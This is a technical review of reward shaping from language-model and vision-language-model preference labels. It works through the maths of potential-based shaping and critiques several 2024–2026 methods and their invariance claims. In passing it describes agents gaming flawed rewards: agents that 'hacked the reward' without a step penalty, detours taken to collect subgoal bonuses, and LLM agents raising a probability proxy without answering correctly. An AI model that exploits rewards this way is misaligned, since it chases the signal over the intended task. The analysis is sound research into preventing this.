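The language model is used only before the agent starts training. During training, the score model computes every reward directly from the grid or the robot's measurements instead of from a description in words. The drawback is that the researchers need pairs from all over the environment before any agent has learned to get there. Lin and colleagues assume they can sample such pairs freely, which they note is true of most simulators but not of the real world.

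VLM-PBRS collects its labels while the agent learns. The agent first explores for 10,000 steps without shaping, and the program stores the camera images. Every 4,000 steps after that, the program draws 20 random pairs of stored images, has the vision-language model label them, and trains the score model further. A run of a million steps uses about 5,000 labels. Images of new situations enter the collection as the agent reaches them, so nobody has to find them in advance. To limit the computation needed for repeated questions, the researchers used fairly small models, with 8 and 16 billion parameters, that run on a single graphics processor.

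Two random images can come from different episodes and show very different amounts of progress, which probably makes many of the comparisons easier. But the agent's reward depends on the difference between one moment and the next, and random pairs rarely contain consecutive moments, so the score model has to infer these small differences from larger ones.

The two methods also treat uncertainty differently. VLM-PBRS ignores a pair when the vision-language model outputs −1, so that output doesn't affect the scores. Lin and colleagues ask about a pair several times, and an even split in the answers moves the pair's two scores closer together.

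#### Squashing, scaling and zeroing the score

Müller and Kudenko turn the score into a potential with the formula

Φ(s) = 0.9 × sigmoid(σ(s))

except in terminal states, where an episode stops and Φ(s) = 0. The shaping term is then γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), with γ = 0.99, and the agent receives it on top of the task reward.

The sigmoid keeps the potential bounded, as the proof of policy invariance requires. It also preserves the states' ranking by score.

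The factor of 0.9 keeps the potential below 1, the reward for reaching the goal. If the potential were C's raw score, moving from C to the goal and ending the episode would earn 1 − 1.792 = −0.792, so the agent would be penalized for its first success. After squashing and scaling, C's potential is 0.771 and the same move earns 0.229. The rule comes from the researchers' earlier analysis of how large a potential can usefully be.

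Setting the potential to zero in terminal states removes the leftover term that could otherwise change which policy is best. In these experiments, the robot earns a reward of 1 for every step on which the object is in place, and reaching the goal doesn't end the episode. Every episode runs for 500 steps at the table or 280 in the kitchen, so the potential is set to zero when time runs out.

Because the score model keeps changing, the program also recalculates the shaping terms of all stored moves after each round of labels.

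In the three-state example, the potentials of A, B and C are 0.45, 0.72 and 0.771. The shaping terms are 0.263 for A to B and 0.044 for B to C. The order is the same as before, but the ratio between the two rewards has grown from about 3.5 to 6, because the sigmoid flattens as scores rise.

This flattening makes the undetermined constant more important. If all three scores were higher by 5, the potentials would be 0.894, 0.898 and 0.899. The improvements would then be too small to make up for the discount, so the two moves would earn about −0.004 and −0.008. Large shifts may be rare, since each label pushes the two scores in opposite directions by equal amounts, but the labels don't rule them out.

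### Asking for a number or a plan

*Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba, 2026) builds a potential without comparisons. A language model first splits the task into subgoals. A second prompt gives it the current subgoal and a description of the state, and asks for a number between 0 and 1 for how close the agent is to completing that subgoal. The potential is this number times a constant, so it is bounded, and there is no score model to fit.

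However, it requires about two language model calls per training step. In their DoorKey experiment, this would have taken weeks on the available hardware, so they turned the shaping off.

Their claim that the method preserves the optimal policy also has a gap. Their shaping term uses the same subgoal before and after a move. Suppose the agent picks up the key, and the state's score for "pick up the key" reaches 1. The subgoal then changes to "open the door", for which the same state scores 0.2. The next shaping term subtracts 0.2 instead of 1, so the agent permanently keeps 0.8, apart from discounting. The agent's actions determine when subgoals change, so these extra rewards could favour a worse policy. Using the new subgoal to score the state after the move would make the shaping terms cancel.

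Zhao and colleagues have a model read the task description and one successful demonstration, then write a list of milestones with values from 0 to 1. In a task that involves taking a cup to a sink, finding the cup is worth 0.10, picking it up 0.25 and reaching the sink with it 0.40. During training, another model identifies which milestone the agent has reached, and that milestone's value becomes the potential. The list fixes both ends of the scale, so there is no constant left to choose. But placing an agent on the list is harder than comparing two contexts. The same seven models were right 74.7% of the time on average, although random guessing would be right only 15% to 20% of the time, compared with 50% when comparing two contexts.

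#### Potentials from written plans

In *Extracting Heuristics from Large Language Models for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bhambri, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2024) prompt the language model to solve a simplified version of the task, then build the potential from its plan. They try two kinds of plan.

In one, the model lists individual moves such as turning left or stepping forward, as if every move worked perfectly. Each state-action pair in the plan then receives the potential. This gives detailed guidance, but the models of the time were poor at writing such plans. For a small DoorKey grid, none of the four models tested produced a valid one unaided. The researchers then added a *verifier*, a program that checks whether each move is possible in the current state, rejects those that aren't, and prompts the model again. With the verifier, one of the four models, GPT-3.5,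 reached the goal, in about 15 moves on average.

The other kind of plan lists only subgoals, such as picking up the key, opening the door and reaching the goal. The potential is the number of subgoals the agent has achieved. The researchers assume they have a separate function that identifies which subgoals hold in a given state. These plans were easier for models to write, and even a plan with a single correct subgoal helped the agent, whereas incomplete lists of moves did not. Verifying them also requires less knowledge, since the verifier mainly checks that the subgoals come in a possible order, but adding a verifier didn't always improve the plan.

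A count of subgoals stays the same while the agent crosses the room towards the key, so it gives no guidance during those steps. A score fitted to comparisons can rise with each step, if the labels are good enough to show such small differences. But a subgoal plan needs far fewer answers from the model, and its mistakes are easier for a person to spot.

### Preferences about how the agent got there

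All of these potentials measure how far the agent has come, but people often also care about how it got there. Suppose a robot has to carry a full cup of coffee from a table to a counter. The undiscounted score differences along its route add up to σ(s_T) − σ(s₀), because the intermediate scores cancel, as in the proof of policy invariance. Two routes with the same first and last states therefore earn the same total, whatever happened on the way.

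Spilling may or may not lower the robot's total reward, depending on what the state records. The table shows total rewards for three routes, using made-up scores and a starting score of 0.

| What the state records | No spill | Spill | Spill, then wiped up and refilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the cup | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Position, coffee in the cup and on the floor | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| All of these, and whether the robot has ever spilled | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |

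If the state contains only the cup's position, the robot loses nothing by spilling the coffee. If the state also records where the coffee is, the robot loses 1.5 by spilling, but it gets all of this back by cleaning up and refilling the cup. For the spill to still lower the robot's total reward after that, the state must also record that the spill happened. An ordinary state would leave this out, because a spill that the robot has completely put right no longer affects what can happen next.

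Asking the model to compare whole trajectories doesn't solve the problem by itself. Suppose it compares a carry with a spill to one without, and prefers the clean one all ten times. If the state records only the cup's position, both trajectories have the same total, so the Bradley–Terry formula gives each a probability of 50% whatever the scores are. Training can't bring the loss on these labels below log 2, or about 0.693.

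A reward that doesn't come from a potential can do better here, because it can subtract 1 on the step where the coffee spills without adding it back later. Learned reward models usually work this way. According to *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (2022), they assume that the value of a trajectory is the sum of separate rewards for its steps.

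Even this is too simple for some preferences. *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (2011) gives the example of a reward that the agent receives only the first time a condition is true, so the reward for a step depends on what happened before it. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) uses *memorylessness* for the opposite assumption, that an agent's preferences between possible futures from a given state don't depend on how it got there.

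The usual remedy is to add the missing memory to the state. Work on non-Markovian reward modelling does this with a hidden state that builds up over the trajectory. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that a little memory is enough in many cases. For the cup, a single yes-or-no entry would be enough, but someone has to realise that it is needed. Otherwise, the score model has to take the whole history as input.

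Zhao and colleagues instead stop the terms from cancelling by multiplying the discount factor by 0.95 when they add up future rewards, but not inside the shaping term. In one of their examples, two routes both reach a potential of 1, but one of them drops to 0 for a step before recovering. With exact shaping and no other discounting, the two routes earn the same reward. With the extra factor, the steady route earns 0.0475 more. A spill followed by a refill would then lower the robot's total reward, provided the potential fell when the coffee spilled. The researchers acknowledge that their method gives up policy invariance.

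In exact shaping, the potential is zero at the end of every episode, so the shaping terms add up to −Φ(s₀) on every route. Even the table's loss of 1.5 for an unrepaired spill therefore disappears from the total. The potential can still steer the robot away from spilling early in training, but only a task reward that penalises spills gives it a lasting reason to avoid them. If the only reward is the undiscounted score difference, the loss remains, so the robot's final behaviour depends on the language model's judgement.

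## Guiding a task reward or replacing it

The influence of the language model's judgement on an agent's final behaviour depends on what other reward the agent receives. In VLM-PBRS, the robot arm gets a task reward whenever the object is in place, and the shaping term only adds guidance. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) also adds an exact shaping term to a bonus for success. Lin and colleagues' agents have no such bonus and learn almost entirely from the change in score, σ(s′) − σ(s).

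Researchers use the term "potential-based" both for rewards that guide learning alongside a task reward and for rewards that replace it. The invariance theorem only helps when there is a task reward, because it guarantees that shaping preserves the set of policies that are optimal for that reward.

### Exact shaping on its own

The exact shaping term, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), is the form with the guarantee, but it gives the agent no goal when used by itself, so it can't train an agent for someone who has preference labels but no task reward. If the potential is bounded and is zero where episodes end, the terms of an episode add up to −Φ(s₀) whatever the agent does. With no other reward, every policy has this same return and is therefore optimal. In DoorKey with a starting potential of 1, an agent that fetches the key, opens the door and reaches the goal has a return of −1, and so does an agent that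 turns on the spot until time runs out.

The theorem still holds when the task reward is zero everywhere. All policies are then equally good, and the shaping term doesn't change that. The agent may still favor states with higher potential early in training, but that preference should fade as its value estimates improve.

### What leaving out the discount factor does

The score-difference reward looks almost the same as exact shaping, yet it does make some policies better than others. Splitting it into two parts shows why:

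σ(s′) − σ(s) = (1 − γ)σ(s′) + [γσ(s′) − σ(s)]

The part in square brackets is an exact shaping term with the score as the potential. The other part is the direct reward, σ(s′), multiplied by 1 − γ. In a task that never ends, the bracketed terms add up to −σ(s₀) for every policy, as long as the score is bounded. Therefore

return from score differences = (1 − γ) × return from direct reward − σ(s₀)

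Multiplying all returns by the same positive number or subtracting the same amount from each doesn't change their order. In an endless task, the score-difference reward and the direct reward therefore have the same optimal policies.

A quick check uses two states, A with a score of 0 and B with a score of 1, and a γ of 0.9. The agent starts in A, and at each step it can stay or move to the other state.

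| Policy | Direct reward | Score difference | Exact shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go back and forth for ever | 5.26 | 0.526 | 0 |
| Move to B and stay there | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Stay in A | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent that goes back and forth receives direct rewards of 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, with a discounted sum of 1/(1 − 0.81), or 5.26. Its score differences are 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on, with a discounted sum of 1/(1 + 0.9), or 0.526. The exact shaping terms alternate between 0.9 and −1. Each −1 comes one step after a 0.9, and the extra step of discounting reduces it to −0.9, so the two cancel. The values in the score-difference column are a tenth of those in the direct-reward column, which matches the formula.

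Walking in circles still earns a positive return under the score-difference reward, because each gain comes one step before the matching loss and so is discounted less. The return of 0.526 also equals the discounted share of time the agent spends in B.

Now suppose the task was to stay in A, but the language model wrongly scored B above A. With a task reward of 1 for every step in A, exact shaping with these scores would leave staying in A as the best policy. With score differences alone, the best policy is to go to B and stay there, even if the discount factor is close to 1. In that case (1 − γ)σ(s′) is small compared with the part in brackets, but it still determines the best policy because the part in brackets has no effect on which policy is best.

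Two rewards with the same optimal policies can differ in how easy they are to learn from. At γ = 0.99, the direct reward gives returns a hundred times as large as the score difference does. An agent has to add up the direct reward over many steps to see that one state is better than another, while the score difference shows the improvement immediately.

### What changes when episodes end

The two rewards also no longer have the same best policy once the agent can end an episode. If the episode ends after N steps in state s_N, the bracketed terms leave γᴺσ(s_N), which is the total discounted reward the agent would collect from receiving (1 − γ)σ(s_N) on every later step. Under the score-difference reward, ending an episode in a state is therefore worth the same as staying there forever.

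Rewarding score differences removes a well-known problem with direct rewards. Suppose the goal has a score of 1 and ends the episode, the square beside it has a score of 0.9, and γ is again 0.9. With the direct reward, an agent on that square gets 1 for entering the goal but 0.9 at every step for staying outside, a discounted total of 9, so it does better by never finishing. With score differences, it gets 0.1 for entering the goal and nothing for staying outside, so it does better by entering.

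The direct reward is also sensitive to the constant that preference labels don't determine. Lowering every score in this example by 2 would leave the score differences unchanged, but entering the goal would then earn −1 and staying outside forever would earn −11. The agent would maximize its return by ending the episode as soon as possible, in any way it could.

Lin and colleagues rescaled the direct reward in their comparison to average zero. An agent then earns a positive reward for every step it spends in a state with an above-average score, which probably includes states near the goal. They tried to correct for such problems by subtracting a fixed penalty at each step. In the grid with one locked door, many of the penalties they tried stopped the direct-reward agents from learning the task, even when the score model was trained on correct labels. Agents that learned from score differences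 were much less sensitive to the size of the penalty.

However, they found that these agents also hacked the reward unless they were given a penalty. In all but one of the main experiments, the agent's reward was the score difference minus a constant. The exception was a robot arm that reaches for a target, which had a penalty on the force it used. These penalties make the method less independent of a task reward than it first appears. In the grid worlds, an agent can end an episode early only by reaching the goal, so a penalty for each step is a simple task reward for getting there quickly. With a penalty of 0.01 per step and γ = 0.99, an agent that never finished would receive a total discounted penalty of 1.

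Counting the last state as permanent can work against the designer. If a robot's episode ends when it falls over, and its score depends mainly on its speed, falling at full speed counts as running at full speed for ever. The direct reward would give the robot a reason to stay upright because it would stop at the fall. Score differences give it that reason only if the score drops as the robot falls, and a penalty for each step makes falling early more attractive.

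A wrong score can also keep the agent away from the goal. Suppose the score model gives 2 to standing at the locked door with the key and 1.5 to reaching the goal. Finishing then counts as keeping a score of 1.5 forever, while waiting at the door counts as keeping a score of 2. The agent will therefore wait at the door unless the step penalty outweighs the difference.

#### The objection from VLM-PBRS

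Müller and Kudenko make this criticism in general terms, pointing out that Lin and colleagues' method departs from potential-based shaping and can therefore learn suboptimal policies. They are right, but restoring the discount factor would not be enough to fix it, because without a task reward every policy would then be equally good. Lin and colleagues also have a different purpose, which is to provide a reward where the environment doesn't supply one. VLM-PBRS, by contrast, needs a person or program to recognise when the object is in place.

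A designer could also add plain score differences to a task reward. The invariance theorem doesn't cover this either, but the possible damage is limited. If the last state of an episode counts as permanent, the added return is a weighted average of the scores of the states the agent visits, minus σ(s₀). The average must lie between the lowest and highest scores, so the added returns of two policies differ by at most the gap between those scores. Adding score differences can therefore reverse the order of two policies only if their task returns differ by less than that gap.

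In DoorKey with scores between 0 and 0.5, an agent that reaches the goal on the 20th step has a task return of 0.83. A policy that never reaches the goal cannot beat it. But reaching the goal on the 22nd step lowers the task return by only 0.016, so the agent might take a slightly longer route through higher-scoring states. Keeping the scores small compared with the task reward gives much, but not all, of the protection of exact shaping.

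### A claim of invariance for wrong scores

Hounwanou and colleagues add their shaping term to a task reward. They claim that errors of any size in the language model's progress scores, in any state, don't change which policies are optimal. This is true if the potential meets the theorem's conditions, but their algorithm breaks those conditions in two places.

One is the change of subgoal, where the shaping terms fail to cancel. Over a whole episode, this adds an extra amount to the return for every change:

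γᵗ × [Φ(s_t, old subgoal) − Φ(s_t, new subgoal)]

Here t is the step at which the subgoal changes. The new subgoal usually starts with a lower potential, so in effect the agent gets a bonus for each subgoal it completes. According to Wang and colleagues, an agent can't collect such one-time bonuses repeatedly, but the bonuses can still change which trajectory is best.

The bonus matters because the plans contain many pointless subgoals. Hounwanou and colleagues asked a language model with 14 billion parameters to plan 20 MiniGrid tasks. Its plans averaged 8 subgoals, compared with about 3.6 in handwritten plans. On average, 5.3 of the 8 matched nothing in the handwritten plan, a typical example being to turn left to face the wall.

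Suppose an agent can complete such a subgoal on the 10th step by taking a three-step detour. The potential drops from 1 to 0.2 when the subgoal changes, so at γ = 0.99 the agent gains 0.8 × 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.72. The detour delays the goal from the 20th step to the 23rd, which lowers the discounted reward for reaching it by about 0.02. If later subgoal changes don't cancel the gain, the agent gets a higher return by facing the wall first.

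The planner also replaces subgoals on a fixed schedule and, in the full algorithm, whenever the agent takes too long on one. An agent could therefore change its potential by waiting.

Random variation in the scores is less serious. The algorithm scores most states twice, once when the agent arrives and once when it leaves, and the language model might output 0.6 the first time and 0.5 the second. If such differences are equally likely to go either way, they cancel on average, whereas finishing a subgoal nearly always raises the score.

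#### The numerical check

The other problem is the end of the episode. The paper's proof holds only for episodes that never end, but Hounwanou and colleagues check the result on a small example in which episodes do end. The example has three states in a row, and the last one is terminal. Going forward from the middle state to the last earns 1. The other action sends the agent back to the first state and earns −0.1. With γ = 0.9, going forward twice is best, with a return of 0.9.

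They tried four potentials, and going forward stayed optimal under all of them. But one of their results shows the error. For a potential of 1 in every state, they report a shaped return of 0.71, which is 0.9 − 1 + 0.81. The 0.81 is the terminal state's potential, discounted over two steps. The theorem requires that potential to be zero, which would have made the return −0.1.

None of their four potentials happened to make this matter. A potential of −20 in the terminal state and 0 in the other two does:

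- Going forward twice returns 0.9 + 0.81 × (−20), or −15.3.
- Staying in the first state for ever returns −0.1/(1 − 0.9), or −1.
- Stepping forward and back for ever returns about −0.47, the best of the three.

The optimal policy no longer finishes the task. In this example, any terminal potential below about −1.7 has the same effect, so the scores don't have to be extreme. One of the paper's four potentials was meant to be adversarial, with values 10 to 20 times as large as the reward. But large values in the first two states are harmless, and only a bad value in the terminal state could have exposed the problem.

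Setting the potential to zero whenever an episode ends would correct this fault. If the problem with the change of subgoal were also corrected, the claim would hold.

The paper's training experiment doesn't show whether the faults matter in practice, because shaping was switched off. The experiment compared an ordinary PPO agent with one that also received the current subgoal as input, on a 6×6 DoorKey grid. PPO succeeded in 28.1% of episodes and the agent with subgoals in 9.3%, but each had three runs and the uncertainty ranges overlap. Both trained for only 30,000 steps, while PPO usually needs about 500,000.

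A different problem did appear in all three runs. The program never counted a subgoal as complete, because it checked for phrases such as "unlock the door" and the language model's wording never matched. The agent with subgoals therefore kept the same instruction throughout, and would have received no bonuses for completing subgoals even with the shaping switched on.

### Shaping in the training of language-model agents

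In 2026, several groups used similar formulas to train agents that are themselves language models. The state is the text so far, and an action might be a search query, a click on a web page or a step in a proof. The task reward usually comes only at the end, for example when the answer is correct, so these agents have the same difficulty as the DoorKey agent.

Exact shaping is possible here under the usual conditions. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) notes that the potential can depend on the entire history, which suits agents whose state is a history. Without discounting, the difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s) has the exact form required, and the potential at the end of the episode is the main thing to get right.

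#### Search and web agents

*Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) trains one language model to search for evidence and another to write the answer. After each search, the second model answers from the evidence collected so far, and the program computes the search reward for that evidence. The searching model receives the change in this reward since the previous turn. The potential is the search reward itself, so it does no harm that the final potential is not zero. Without discounting, the changes add up to the final reward minus its starting value, so they spread the same reward over the turns.

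The score can also replace the task reward. *IG-Search* (2026) describes a method called IGPO, which rewards the agent each turn by the change in the log-probability that its own model gives to the correct answer. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* warns that such measures may be unreliable. An agent rewarded for the total change would learn to raise that probability, which is not quite the same as answering correctly.

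Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026), in *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, train agents to carry out tasks on websites, such as finding an order or copying a code repository. Their method, MiRA, uses a large language model to split each task into subgoals and check which ones the agent has completed. A second network learns to estimate progress, P(s), on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent receives

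r + α[P(s′) − P(s)]

where r is 1 for success and 0 otherwise, and α sets the weight of the progress term. The researchers discount rewards but leave γ out of this difference, and they say that practical methods like theirs give up strict policy invariance.

As worked out above, the progress term can add at most α to the gap between two policies' returns. The agent can keep some of the progress reward without succeeding, for example by stopping with two thirds of the subgoals done. In the researchers' check, about 21% of the attempts that completed every subgoal still failed, and about 40% of the successful attempts had skipped at least one subgoal.

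The way MiRA updates the agent weakens the guarantee further. Part of the update scores an action by its immediate reward plus the change in the estimated chance of success. With exact shaping, a correct value estimate would be lower by the potential in every state, which would cancel the shaping term. MiRA trains its estimate on success alone, which Wang, Gooding and colleagues argue keeps the agent focused on the real task. But then nothing in this part of the update cancels the progress term, so it may penalize the agent for leaving a page to look something up, even if the task requires it. The rest of the update uses the rewards of the whole attempt, so it can offset some of this penalty.

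MiRA nevertheless outperformed the alternatives tested. On a benchmark of 165 web tasks, a model with 12 billion parameters succeeded on 43.0% when trained with MiRA and 35.1% when trained with WebRL, an earlier method without the progress term. That is a difference of about 13 tasks. The experiments didn't include an exact shaping term, so the result can't show whether giving up the guarantee helped, hurt or made no difference.

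#### Rewarding the quality of reasoning

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, start from preference labels, as VLM-PBRS does. A language model compares two chains of reasoning that both lead to the correct answer, and a Bradley–Terry score model learns from 103,000 such comparisons. The reward for an answer is then

r_v × (1 − α + α × sigmoid(score))

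where r_v is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. With α = 0.2, a wrong answer earns nothing and a correct one earns between 0.8 and 1, depending on the reasoning.

Zhang and colleagues state that this preserves the set of optimal policies, but it does so only in a weaker sense. Under r_v alone, all policies that always answer correctly are equally good, while the combined reward is higher for those with higher-scoring reasoning. If a model could answer every question correctly, the combined reward would still lead it to do so. For a model that can't, maximizing the combined reward may mean giving up some accuracy for style. For example, a policy that is right 95% of the time with a sigmoid value of 0.1 earns 0.78 on average, while one that is right 85% of the time with a value of 0.9 earns 0.83.

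The training algorithm, GRPO, gives the score more weight than α alone would. It samples several answers to the same question, subtracts their average reward from each and divides by the standard deviation. If all the answers are correct, their rewards differ only through the score, so the division cancels α and the score has its full effect however small α is.

The combined reward improved accuracy. A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 46.0% on five mathematics benchmarks when trained with it and 44.0% when trained with r_v alone. Raising α to 0.8 lowered the average to 43.8%, so the benefit depended on correctness remaining the larger part of the reward.

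#### Rewarding steps in a proof

*Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) replaces the language model's judgement with checks by Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. A Lean proof is a series of steps called tactics. If the whole proof is valid, each tactic gets a reward of 1. If it isn't, each tactic before the first error gets −0.05, and each tactic from the error onward gets −0.1. The model also receives a reward for the proof as a whole.

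Kim and Yun interpret the tactic rewards as potential-based shaping without discounting. They set the potential to zero at the end of a proof and work backwards, choosing each earlier potential so that the differences match the rewards. Any sequence of rewards can be matched this way, so the match doesn't show that the rewards come from a potential in the theorem's sense. For a valid proof with three tactics, the starting potential is −3. For a failed attempt at the same theorem with an error in the third tactic, it is 0.2. Both attempts start from the same state, where a potential in the theorem's sense would have only one value, whatever the agent does next. Kim and Yun say they claim no formal guarantee and use the theory only to understand their design.

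The gains were modest. With 64 attempts per problem, one of their models proved 59.2% of the theorems in the MiniF2F benchmark, compared with 57.9% after training on whole-proof rewards alone. Both versions proved 19% of the theorems in ProofNet, a benchmark of university-level mathematics.

They also describe a failed attempt at a 2019 International Mathematical Olympiad problem that asks for all functions satisfying a certain equation. The model repeatedly substituted particular numbers into the equation, then called a tactic for linear arithmetic that couldn't handle the problem. Lean accepted all the substitutions, so each got the milder penalty of −0.05, although none brought the proof closer. Kim and Yun's ideal potential, the probability of completing the proof from the current point, would have stayed low throughout.

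## What happens when the model ranks wrongly

When a language model misranks two states, it may answer differently if researchers ask about the same pair again, or it may make the same mistake every time. In DoorKey, for example, a square beside the dividing wall can be very close to the goal in a straight line. A model that treats this closeness as progress will prefer that square however often researchers ask.

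*Label accuracy* is the share of labels that agree with a correct ranking, and *label consistency* is how often the model gives the same answer about the same pair. A model can be perfectly consistent and still be wrong. Lin and colleagues treat inconsistency as a sign of error. Their method gives the agent a small reward where the answers conflict and a large one where they agree, whether or not the answers are correct.

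### Conflicting answers flatten the score

Their central theorem is the even-split case of the log-odds result: as the answers about two states approach an even split, the best gap between the scores shrinks to zero. If half the answers favour state B over state A, and q is the probability the score model gives to B being better, the loss for the pair is

L = −½ log q − ½ log(1 − q) = −½ log[q(1 − q)]

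The product q(1 − q) is largest at q = ½, so the loss is smallest there. The two scores are then equal, so the agent earns nothing for moving from A to B. When the answers are split almost evenly, the reward is close to zero. The best gap between the scores is 0.20 if 55% of the answers favour B and 0.04 if 51% do.

The proof considers one pair by itself, but most states appear in several pairs. Suppose the answers about A and B split evenly, while 8 out of 10 favour C over A and 8 out of 10 favour B over C. The best fit to all three pairs then puts B about 0.83 above A. This seems reasonable, since the other answers suggest that B is better, but it means an even split doesn't guarantee a zero reward.

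To illustrate the theorem, Lin and colleagues mapped the score of each square the agent could stand on in the grid with two locked doors. When every label was correct and unanimous, the scores rose smoothly from the starting room to the final room, roughly along the right route. When the answers split evenly for every pair, all squares had the same score. In a third map, the answers split evenly only for pairs inside one block of squares, and the scores outside the block still rose along the route.

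Answers can also conflict in a circle, as in the earlier example where the model favours B over A, C over B and A over C, each by 8 to 2. The best fit then gives all three the same score. From equal scores, raising B's score improves the fit to the answers about A and B but worsens the fit to those about B and C by the same amount, and the same is true of changing A's or C's score. The loss is convex in the scores, so it has no other low point.

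The flattening seems useful when a circular ranking is a mistake, because such a ranking gives no usable direction, but in some tasks the correct ranking is circular. *VLM-AR3L* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an environment called RingWorld, in which the agent has to keep moving clockwise round a closed loop. Each position is better than the one before it, so correct labels form a circle. Agents that received a score for each state failed to learn the task. Agents succeeded when their reward came from a network that compares the current observation directly with an earlier one. The reward is 1 for progress and −1 for regress if the network is confident and its answer reverses when the two observations are swapped. Otherwise the reward is 0.

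No potential can produce a reward that lets the agent gain on every lap. RingWorld requires such a reward, but in an ordinary task it could lead the agent to go in circles, as the bicycle did.

### How accurate the labels were in 2024

Lin and colleagues measured the label accuracy of four language models from 2023 and 2024, using 1,000 pairs of consecutive states from each grid world. Each cell in the table shows the accuracy of the language model's own labels, followed by the accuracy of the score model they trained on such labels.

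| Grid world | Llama-3 8B | Mixtral | Llama-3 70B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lock | 0.69 / 0.77 | 0.76 / 0.89 | 0.93 / 0.98 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| One locked door | 0.54 / 0.55 | 0.65 / 0.74 | 0.89 / 0.97 | 0.98 / 0.98 |
| Two locked doors | 0.58 / 0.66 | 0.60 / 0.66 | 0.90 / 0.96 | 0.99 / 0.99 |

Guessing would give 0.5, so Llama-3 8B was barely better than chance once there was a door to unlock, while GPT-4 made almost no mistakes. The score model was never less accurate than its labels and usually more accurate, probably because scattered mistakes about similar states partly cancel out. But if the language model gets a whole region of the grid wrong in the same way, the score model will learn the mistake.

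When Llama-3 8B or Mixtral labeled each pair only once, none of the agents learned either of the tasks with locked doors. In the one-door task, the agents failed even though the score model trained on Mixtral's labels ranked 74% of pairs correctly, perhaps because a single falsely high score on the way to the goal can be enough to keep an agent there.

### Asking again

The weaker models' labels left room for improvement, and the simplest way to get it is to ask about each pair several times. Suppose each answer is right with probability 0.6, independently of the others. A majority of five answers is right if at least three of them are, which has probability

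10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68

If each answer is independently right 60% of the time, a majority vote over ten answers, with ties settled by a coin toss, is right about 73% of the time. Accuracy rises slowly with more votes, and only if the model is right more often than not. If each answer is right only 40% of the time, five votes lower the accuracy to 32% and ten lower it to 27%.

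Lin and colleagues' score model benefits from repeated answers for the same reason, although it uses the share of answers on each side instead of a majority vote. A single answer shows only whether the language model ranked B above or below A. As answers accumulate, the share of correct ones approaches 60%, and the fitted score gap approaches log(0.6/0.4), or 0.405, in the right direction. Independent errors at a steady rate therefore make the rewards smaller without reversing them.

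To test the effect of wrong rankings, Lin and colleagues took correct labels for the grid with two locked doors and added random errors, leaving between 60% and 90% of the labels right. They made up to ten copies of the labels, each with its own errors, to imitate asking the model repeatedly. Agents learned better with more copies. At 60% accuracy, their average return rose from 0 with one copy to almost the best possible with ten.

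The result is striking, but the researchers made the errors independent, which is the assumption most in doubt for a real model. The test also doesn't separate the benefit of repeating a question from the benefit of having ten times as many labels. Asking once about each of ten times as many different pairs might have helped as much.

They then asked Mixtral five times about each of 1,000 to 2,200 pairs per environment. Over five training runs in each environment, agents with score differences fitted to these answers learned faster and earned more than agents with single-answer labels or with the direct reward. The improvement was largest in the grid with one locked door. If Mixtral's errors there had been independent, a majority vote over five answers would have raised its accuracy from 65% to about 76%. Lin and colleagues don't report the accuracy of the combined answers, so it isn't clear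 how close they came to that. But some of Mixtral's errors must have varied from one answer to the next, because asking again improved the agents' results.

#### Why repetition cannot correct a consistent mistake

Two models can both rank pairs correctly 60% of the time, where the first has a 60% chance of ranking any pair correctly on each query and the second always ranks the same 60% of pairs correctly and the rest wrongly. A majority vote over ten queries per pair raises the first model's accuracy to 73% but leaves the second's at 60%.

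The consistent model's mistakes also do more damage to the score. All ten of its answers agree, so the fitted gap is as large as training allows, and the agent earns a large reward for a move in the wrong direction. The theorem doesn't help here because it applies only where the answers conflict. Most real models probably lie between these extremes. Repeating the questions makes it clearer which answer the model tends to give about each pair, but not whether that answer is right.

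Asking different models helps only as far as their mistakes differ. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied ten language models used as judges and found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of any two. A standard formula for correlated votes turns n judges with correlation ρ into

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For ten judges this is 10/2.89, or about 3.5. At the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than five. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) puts the value of its panel at only 2.0 to 2.4 independent votes, and its best single judge did better than the whole panel. Neither panel ranked the states of an agent, so the exact numbers may not carry over. But repeated answers from one model have even more in common than answers from different models, and their errors are probably more strongly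 correlated.

### A preference for the second image

Measurements from VLM-PBRS give examples of consistent mistakes. For each of seven robot tasks, Müller and Kudenko took 100 images from runs by expert policies and asked a vision-language model about every pair in both orders, for a total of 10,000 questions per task. They ranked the images by the object's distance from its goal position and broke ties by the gripper's distance from the object. They used Ovis2 (16 billion parameters) for the four tabletop tasks and Qwen3-VL (8 billion) for the three kitchen tasks. The table leaves out "no difference" answers.

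| Task | Label accuracy | Answers that chose the second image |
|---|---|---|
| Press a button | 0.594 | 81% |
| Open a window | 0.547 | 94% |
| Open a drawer | 0.477 | 94% |
| Open a door | 0.485 | 89% |
| Open a microwave | 0.753 | 42% |
| Turn a burner knob | 0.702 | 43% |
| Flip a light switch | 0.604 | 60% |

Every image came first as often as it came second, so an unbiased model would choose the second image about half the time. Ovis2 chose the second image at least 80% of the time on every task. A model that always chose the second image would be right 49.5% of the time (not 50%, because 100 of the 10,000 questions compare an image with itself). Ovis2 was right slightly less often than that on the drawer and door tasks.

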